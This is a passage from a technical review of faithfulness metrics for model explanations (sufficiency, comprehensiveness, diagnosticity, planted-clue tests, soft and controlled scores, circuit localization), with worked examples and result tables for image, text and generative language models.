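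SHAP and gradient × input did worse than a random order there. Both can give pixels negative values, so the pixels that supposedly counted against the prediction were removed first. Removing them should raise the model's confidence, but on 59% of the images it was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.80 or less, both explainers beat the random order.

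The two scores also conflicted on individual images. For SHAP, the fall in the prediction when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of 0.77 across images with the fall when the least important were removed first. A large fall is good in the first case and bad in the second, so SHAP tended to do badly by one score on the images where it did well by the other. A likely reason is that some predictions are fragile and fall whichever pixels are removed.

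Metrics can agree much better when researchers compare how they rank explainers over many settings. *DocXEval* (2026) tested explainers on models that read documents as both text and images. AOPC, sufficiency and three other faithfulness metrics ranked the explainers in much the same order, although two other metrics agreed with none of the rest. But metrics that remove features in similar ways can share the same flaw, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

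Metrics can disagree without either being wrong. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish metrics that measure the same thing with different errors from metrics that test different claims, and they place sufficiency and sensitivity in the second group. On this view, users should decide which claim they need to test instead of looking for the one correct metric.

This argument is convincing for sufficiency and sensitivity, but less so when the same score gives different results with different replacement colors. Tomsett and colleagues found that gradient × input did best on sensitivity with the mean color, while SHAP did best with random colors. Few people who ask which pixels mattered have a particular replacement color in mind. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others.

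### Can the scores recognize random numbers?

Chan and colleagues propose a simple test of validity, called diagnosticity. If u and v are two explanations of the same prediction, the diagnosticity of a metric F is:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Calculating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which u is known to be more faithful than v, but nobody has that information. Chan and colleagues therefore took u from a real explainer and gave every word in v a random importance value. If u is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε in each pair, the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by less than ε, apart from sampling error.

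They used three datasets of film reviews and news, a BERT model and a convolutional network, and 8,000 pairs for each combination. The explainers were LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of plain and integrated gradients:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (confidence rises as more important words are added) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
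| Correlation between importance and single removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top word flips the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend sensitivity and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few runs of the model. The metric in the last row usually gives both explanations the same score, because removing one word rarely changes the class. A tie counts as a failure, so the low figures don't mean that this metric scores random numbers higher.

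A metric should at least rate explainers above random numbers, but sensitivity failed to do so on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Passing this test also doesn't show that a metric can tell a good explainer from a mediocre one, which is what people usually want to know. A metric could pass while ignoring the model. For example, one that rewarded rankings with emotional words near the top would probably rate most explainers above random numbers on film reviews, but it would be measuring plausibility.

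Real explainers may not always give the better explanation in these pairs. In the retraining tests by Hooker and colleagues, plain and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking on images. If something similar happened in just 5% of the pairs, the possible error would be larger than the three-point gap between sensitivity and sufficiency on BERT. The choice of explainers may also have favored the two scores, because LIME and occlusion test a model by removing words, as the scores do.

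The monotonicity result is another reason for caution, because small changes in a metric can apparently determine whether it distinguishes random numbers from an explainer's output. Zhou and Shah tested a closely related metric, and a random ranking scored better on it than every explainer. Their version uses only the order of the words, while Chan and colleagues' version also uses the importance values.

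### Planting the answer

A stronger test starts with data in which the researcher knows what the model must use. Zhou and Shah took film-review sentences and replaced their labels with random ones, so that the original words no longer helped to predict the label. They then added a clue to each text and trained a model on the result. To do better than chance, the model has to use the clue. They planted three kinds:

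- Short: a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", depending on the label, at the beginning or end of the text.
- Long: a whole sentence in the same place, such as "A total waste of time." or "I like this movie."
- Replacement: changes to common words throughout the text. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all become "a" for one label and "the" for the other. On average, this changed 27% of the words.

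In the two-sided version, both classes contain clues. In the one-sided version, only one class does, so the absence of a clue indicates the other class. Zhou and Shah did not score texts without an inserted clue, since a ranking of the words present can't show that the model reacted to a clue's absence.

They used two measures from Bastings and colleagues (2022). For a text with n clue words, precision is the share of those words that appear in the top n of the ranking. Normalized rank is the position of the lowest-ranked clue word divided by the number of words in the text, so lower is better. For example, if a 20-word text has four clue words and a ranking puts them in places 1, 2, 3 and 10, the precision is 3/4 = 0.75 and the normalized rank is 10/20 = 0.50.

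The first four columns below give precision for the inserted clues. The last two are averages over all six versions, including replacements. "Best-scoring" is the ranking from the beam search that maximizes sensitivity minus sufficiency.

| Explainer | Short, two-sided | Short, one-sided | Long, two-sided | Long, one-sided | Average precision | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
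| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Best-scoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Nearly all the explainers found the short clues. Plain gradients ranked the one-sided clue first only about half the time, but they usually put it near the top, with a normalized rank of 0.08 (the best possible is 0.06).

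The best-scoring ranking shows whether high removal scores lead to the planted words. It had the highest precision, 0.92, on long one-sided clues. Zhou and Shah explain that the one-sided version matches how the scores work, because deleting the clue turns the text into a typical example of the other class. In the two-sided version, deleting the clue leaves a text that belongs to neither class, and precision was 0.67. On replacements, where the search can delete a "the" but can't turn it into an "a", precision was 0.60 in the two-sided version and 0.54 in the one-sided version. SHAP's precision was higher on both, at 0.65 and 0.62.

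Average precision agrees fairly well with the removal scores. On the ordinary film-review model, the best-scoring ranking, LIME and SHAP have both the highest sensitivity and the highest average precision. Integrated gradients, however, drop from fourth place on sensitivity to last among the explainers on average precision. The overall agreement is moderately good evidence that the removal scores are valid, at least for deletion in short texts.

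Normalized rank orders the explainers very differently, with plain gradients best on average and SHAP worst. Yet plain gradients had by far the lowest sensitivity of any explainer on the ordinary model. On long one-sided clues, SHAP's normalized rank was 0.98, worse than the random ranking's 0.88. Zhou and Shah think plain gradients do better here than on the removal scores because of a mismatch between the scores and these clues. The two sets of results also come from different models, so plain gradients may have explained the retrained ones better.

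Neither measure is a perfect test of a ranking, because a model doesn't have to use every word in a planted sentence. If the sentence is "A total waste of time.", a model can predict the label from "waste" alone, and a faithful ranking may well put "of" near the bottom. This affects normalized rank most, since it depends entirely on the lowest-ranked clue word. Only the short clues avoid the problem, because each is a single word.

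### Models with nothing to find

In late 2025, Kamp and colleagues did the opposite kind of check by training models on random punctuation, where no feature deserved to be at the top of a ranking. A fair explainer should then put each position at the top about equally often. They measured each explainer's distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, on strings containing each punctuation mark once, the distance was 0.44 for plain gradients and between 0.23 and 0.31 for the other explainers.

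Every explainer got close to zero on both removal scores, so neither showed plain gradients to be the worst. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the scores can't detect biased explainers on models that have failed to learn their task.

This limits where the scores are useful, but it is little evidence about their validity on models that work. If a model's output hardly changes whichever words it receives, no ranking can do much better than another, and scores near zero describe the model correctly. Reading sufficiency alone can mislead, since 0 normally indicates a very good ranking. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating near-zero scores as a warning about the model instead.

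### Do planted clues represent ordinary models?

A common objection to planted tests is that their models are unusually simple. When researchers assign labels at random and plant one obvious clue to them, the rest of the text doesn't help a model predict the label, while an ordinary classifier may combine dozens of weak signals. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that the method covers only the kinds of reasoning that researchers can induce by changing the data.

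In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues generated images by fixed rules so that they would know the correct importance maps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what they later found with more complex models and datasets.

Planted tests are therefore better at identifying bad explainers than at confirming good ones. We have little reason to trust an explainer on harder cases if it can't find the only word the model can use. But an explainer that finds the word may still fail when features interact or when the evidence is spread over a long text.

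Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use a test that needs no planted clue. They arrange four training images in a two-by-two grid, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. An explainer should place most of its positive importance on the two images from the class being explained. The test works on an ordinary classifier, but the answers are only approximate. It assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in images of that class, and it can't show which pixels within an image matter. The grid may also be unlike the single images the model was trained on.

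*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues against answer keys more generally. A key that depends only on the input stays the same when the model changes, even if the new model uses other features, and one that depends only on the model, such as a linear model's weights, stays the same for every input. The paper also rejects removal scores, because they depend on how the model behaves on artificial inputs. Its alternative, AXE, measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output, using real examples from the dataset.

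AXE avoids unfamiliar inputs, but a feature can predict a model's output without influencing it. If every scan with a tumor also has a label in the corner, the label predicts the diagnosis even for a model that uses only the tumor. Removing the label and running the model again would show that the label doesn't influence the diagnosis, because the diagnosis would stay the same.

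## Can the scores be used on language models that generate text?

Yes, but the tester first has to turn a passage of text into a number, and how they do this can change which explainer scores best. A text generator may also have learned a fact in training, so its answer can stay the same when the tester removes the sentence that states the fact, whether or not the model had used that sentence. Researchers also apply the two scores to a model's internal parts, where several of the problems with removing words also occur.

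### Turning a passage into a number

To compute the scores for a classifier, the tester subtracts from a single probability. A text generator produces a passage instead, and it may write something quite different after the tester removes part of the prompt. There are three common choices of f(x) for a text generator.

The first is the probability of the original answer. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester can therefore feed it the altered prompt followed by the original answer and multiply the probabilities it gives the answer's tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses this probability in deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models.

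The product gets very small for long answers. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005, so no removal can lower it by more than that. Using the natural logarithm of the product solves this problem, because it falls by 5.9 if a removal lowers every token's probability to 0.80.

Another difficulty is that the model predicts each token from the earlier part of the answer as well as from the prompt. Once "She was born in Warsaw, the capital of" is in place, the model hardly needs the prompt to predict "Poland". If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may restate a fact the tester removed, and the final answer will stay likely even with that fact gone from the prompt.

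The second choice is the shift in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A common measure is the Hellinger distance, where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i before and after the removal:

H = (1/√2) × √( Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² )

The Hellinger distance compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after a removal. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.10, and a removal changes both to 0.50. The distance is 0.32. If the removal instead makes the model certain of "Paris", the distance is 0.23, even though the original answer has become more likely. Unlike ordinary sensitivity, the distance therefore counts a gain in confidence as damage.

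The third choice is to use a second model as a judge. The first model writes a new passage from the altered prompt, and the judge decides whether the new passage entails the original one. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. But the new passage can vary from run to run, so the tester has to average over several runs.

The tester also has to choose the features. They can be tokens, sentences or, for a system that answers from retrieved files, whole documents. Removing a sentence usually leaves readable text, but it can't show which word in the sentence mattered.

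*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a word without removing it. The method averages the probability of the original response over every token that could replace the word, weighting each token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The word's importance is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the actual word to this average.

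Suppose a response has a probability of 0.20 with the actual word and 0.02 with any other. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual word 10% likely, the average probability of the response is 0.038 and the word's importance is 1.66. If the rest of the prompt makes the word 99% likely, the average is 0.198 and the importance is 0.01. The response depends on the word equally in both cases, but the measure reflects what the word adds to the rest of the prompt, so predictable words receive low scores.

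Negative values can still help improve a prompt. In one prompt that Shilpika and colleagues tested, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question about a space probe, and part of the label "Passage" had a negative value. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

### Blurring words instead of deleting them

The ordinary scores use only the order of an explainer's values, not their size. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use the values themselves. They developed their method on classifiers, and Zhao and Boxuan Shan later adapted it to text generators.

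Each token's embedding is a list of numbers, and each token has an importance between 0 and 1. The method sets some of the numbers to zero at random:

1. For soft sufficiency, it keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's importance. A token with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers.
2. For soft comprehensiveness, it keeps each number with a probability of 1 minus the importance, so the same token keeps about 20%.
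3. It runs the model on both blurred texts and divides each fall in probability by the fall for an input of all zeros. Soft sufficiency is 1 minus this ratio, and soft comprehensiveness is the ratio itself.

Higher scores are better for both measures. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.90 for the full text and 0.50 for an all-zero input, a drop of 0.40. If the first blurred text gives 0.80, a drop of 0.10, soft sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. If the second gives 0.70, a drop of 0.20, soft comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

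Zhao and Aletras checked how often a real explainer's values did better than random ones on each score, using five explainers and four datasets. For comprehensiveness, the share rose from 0.394 with ordinary deletion to 0.529 with blurring. For sufficiency, it rose from 0.349 to 0.462.

The improvement is clear, but the results are still low. Choosing at random would give 0.50 if there were no ties, and Chan and colleagues had found about 0.75 for the ordinary scores with other explainers. Ties may explain part of the gap, because the formulas treat any rise in probability as no change, and a tie counts as a failure. A flaw that later work found in the soft scores may also contribute.

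### Controlling how much text remains

An explainer that gives every word a high importance keeps nearly the whole text in the soft sufficiency test and removes nearly all of it in the soft comprehensiveness test. Both scores should therefore look good even if the explainer is poor. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a version of the soft scores for text generators and measured change with the Hellinger distance.

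Random importance values kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Without a control for the amount of text kept, the random values scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency, better than all six established explainers in the comparison, which scored between 0.032 and 0.089.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of an explainer's values to the same power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

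(1/m) × Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here s_i is the importance of word i, and m is the number of words. Suppose one explainer gives four words the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.40. Another gives the squares of those values, 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.27. For a target of 0.40, α is 1 for the first explainer and 0.5 for the second, which makes their values identical. The original soft scores would have differed between the two explanations.

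They repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random versions of the text at each target, and report the area under the resulting curve. For longer answers, they do this at every fifth generated token. Their formula applies the random choice to a word's whole embedding, so each altered text still has complete words missing, and the blurring appears only in the average.

The largest model they tested was Llama-3.1-70B. These are its averages over three classification datasets and two sets of longer generated answers:

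| Explainer | Controlled soft sufficiency | Controlled soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | **0.619** | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | **0.420** |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Attention scores best on sufficiency, and Grad-ELLM, a new method by Huang and Chan that combines gradients with attention, scores best on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan conclude that Grad-ELLM is good at covering evidence broadly, while sparser explainers are sometimes better at picking out a small set of words that preserves the prediction.

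The evidence for Grad-ELLM is weaker than its first place suggests. Its lead over attention on comprehensiveness is only 0.004. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also tried up to five settings for how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, and kept the best one. If they chose it by the soft scores, as their description implies, they partly tuned the method on the same scores they used to evaluate it.

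The ranking of methods depends on the choice of datasets too. Grad-ELLM also had the best average comprehensiveness on both smaller models, but on one of them, scores were around 2 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and below 1 on every other dataset. (A score exceeds 1 when removing the important words changes the output more than removing everything.) Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention would have come first on that model.

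With the control, random values come last on sufficiency, as they should. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the seven real explainers on the 70B model. On the smaller models, most explainers beat random values only when more than half the text's importance was retained or removed. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the explainers rank the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike ordinary text.

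### Whole sentences and closed models

Many commercial models return only text, which leaves the judge as the main option. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, define both scores for this case. An explainer selects prompt sentences for one sentence of the answer. The model then writes a new answer from the selected sentences alone and another from the rest of the prompt:

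Generative sufficiency = how much of the original sentence survives with only the selected sentences

Generative comprehensiveness = how much of it survives without them

A good selection has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is usually a loss, so this definition reverses its sign. The faithfulness gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, and higher is better.

They tested explainers on short biographies that the models wrote from lists of facts, and measured survival in three ways. One was an entailment judge. Another was the similarity between the original sentence and the closest new one. The third was the probability of the original sentence, rescaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

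| Explainer | Entailment | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to rate the sentences | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI, their trained explainer | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama, asked about its own answer | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Text matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

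Text matching selects prompt sentences that share wording with the answer, without using the model. It does worse than Llama's account of its own answer when f(x) measures entailment, but far better than every other method when f(x) measures probability. Rezaee and colleagues explain that copied phrases help to preserve the probability of the original wording. Text matching may still be right, since a biography written from a list of facts probably does copy them, but its rank depends almost entirely on the choice of f(x).

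Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard. When they compare ESCI with explainers that use the model's internals, they report only entailment, because a probability score would favor explainers that work with the same probabilities. Ju and colleagues raised the same worry about deletion tests.

Their judge normally assigns probabilities to entailment, contradiction and neutral, but they drop the neutral option, so a fact that is missing from the new text can look half preserved. If the new biography doesn't mention a birthplace, for example, the right verdict on a sentence about the birthplace is neutral. Suppose the judge's raw scores are 1 for entailment, 1 for contradiction and 5 for neutral. Entailment gets a probability of 0.02 with all three options, but 0.50 without neutral.

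If random selections contained half of the sentences, their average gap should be about 0, because the two halves would be interchangeable. A gap of −0.244 suggests that they usually contained less than half of the prompt. Every sentence with a positive value counts as selected, so explainers can select different amounts of text, a problem Huang and Chan corrected when the features were words. Some of the explainers' lead over random selection may come from selecting more text.

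### Facts the model already knows

Rezaee and colleagues told the models to use only the facts in the prompt, but the models still produced much of each target sentence without the selected facts, whichever explainer had chosen them. With ESCI's selections, comprehensiveness measured by entailment was 0.512 for Llama and 0.572 for Gemma-2-9B. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training.

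Suppose a prompt about Marie Curie includes the sentence "She was born in Warsaw", and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98. Without the sentence, the model uses what it learned in training and gives 0.95, so the sensitivity is only 0.03. The model may have relied on its training both times, or it may have used the sentence when it was there. The sentence and the learned fact are redundant, like the two features of an "or" model, but the tester can remove only the sentence.

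The model's memory also distorts sufficiency. An irrelevant sentence that names Curie may be enough for the model to write "Warsaw", so the sentence looks sufficient. Subtracting the result for an empty prompt doesn't fully correct this, because an empty prompt lacks the name that triggers the memory.

A tester can learn more by changing the sentence than by removing it. If the prompt says that Curie was born in Lisbon and the model writes "Lisbon", it is using the prompt. If it still writes "Warsaw", what it learned in training has probably overridden the sentence. Neither result establishes how the model handled the original prompt, because a conflict between the prompt and its training may change its behavior. Prompts about invented people avoid this conflict, but they test the model only on facts it couldn't have learned in training.

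### Comparing a model with its pruned versions

Tropeano and colleagues' study of pruned attention layers shows how hard it is to compare scores after a model has changed. They measured how much each attention layer altered its input and removed the layers that altered it least, one at a time. They scored LIME and SHAP on 200 texts from each of eight datasets. The answers were short labels or multiple-choice options, so the study is closer to classification than to open-ended writing.

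Accuracy often stayed steady while the scores varied widely, especially on datasets with short labels. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the score for a label of one or two tokens is noisy, while longer labels average out some of the noise.

Removing one layer from Llama-3 hardly changed its accuracy on BoolQ (0.821 to 0.820), but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088, and its sufficiency worsened from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, the two scores were close to their original values, at 0.342 and 0.125.

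In an additive model, the sum of the two scores depends on the model and not on the ranking. Here the sum fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so the model probably still depended on the words about as much as before, and LIME's rankings may really have been worse. In the earlier Mistral example, by contrast, the sum fell from 0.49 to 0.05. The worse result here could also have come from a fault in that one run, since the problem disappeared when more layers were removed. Comparing the sums is only a rough check for models whose features interact.

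Pruning can also raise a score while making the model much less accurate. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 lowered its accuracy on tweets with three possible labels from 0.520 to 0.350, close to guessing, but raised LIME's comprehensiveness score from 0.016 to 0.272. The higher score is not evidence that the pruned model is easier to explain.

The study supports its recommendation to check more than accuracy after pruning, because a model with the same accuracy can respond very differently to missing words. It is much weaker evidence that pruning made explanations less faithful. Showing this would require random rankings and the attainable limits for each pruned model, as in any comparison between models.

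### Replacing activations instead of words

The features can also be parts of the model itself. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that produce a particular behavior. One standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". An explainer ranks the model's connections by how much they contribute to the answer "Mary".

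*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* tests such rankings by keeping the top-ranked connections and replacing what passes through the others with activations from a different input. The measure m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and the share of the behavior that a circuit recovers is

(m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

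The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages this share over circuits of many sizes, so it is a kind of normalized sufficiency, and higher is better. A second measure, CMD, averages the share's distance from 1, so lower is better.

The two measures disagree about GIM, the explainer that the paper proposes. GIM's average CPR was 2.13, and the next-best explainer's was 1.56. Values above 1 mean that the circuit separated the right answer from the wrong one more strongly than the full model did, as happens when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. The two explainers tied at 0.07 on CMD, which penalizes this. CPR is more useful for finding what supports an answer, and CMD for finding a smaller copy of the model's behavior. Negative sufficiency in text involves the same choice.

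Redundancy also occurs in language models that generate text. An attention layer gives each position in the text a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the information from those positions. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and contain the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If the tester removes the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the tester removes both scores. The paper calls this attention self-repair and reports it in every input examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

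GIM changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of removing such scores together. This assumes that a change would affect all the interacting scores at once, which may be false for some inputs, according to the paper. Removing many components together could reveal the redundancy that a test removing one at a time would miss.

The paper also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately for each layer, replacing token representations with the layer's average. All the explainers did worse in the top layers. They may be less faithful there, or the best and worst attainable scores may differ between layers. Comparing raw scores from two layers therefore has the same problem as comparing them from two models.

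Unfamiliar inputs are a concern here too, because a layer may never have received anything like the averaged activations during training. Madsen and colleagues would consider such a test valid only if the model had been trained on similar activations. Activations taken from another real sentence are individually more natural, but the mixture of the two sentences may still be unfamiliar to the model.

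The objection about memory changes more. A tester who can edit only the prompt cannot remove a fact the model recalls from training, but testers can now replace the components that recall it. If replacing them changes the answer only when the source sentence is missing, the model can answer from either the sentence or memory. Removing either one alone would then leave the answer unchanged, so to find out which the model used with the sentence present, the tester would have to follow the activations in that run.
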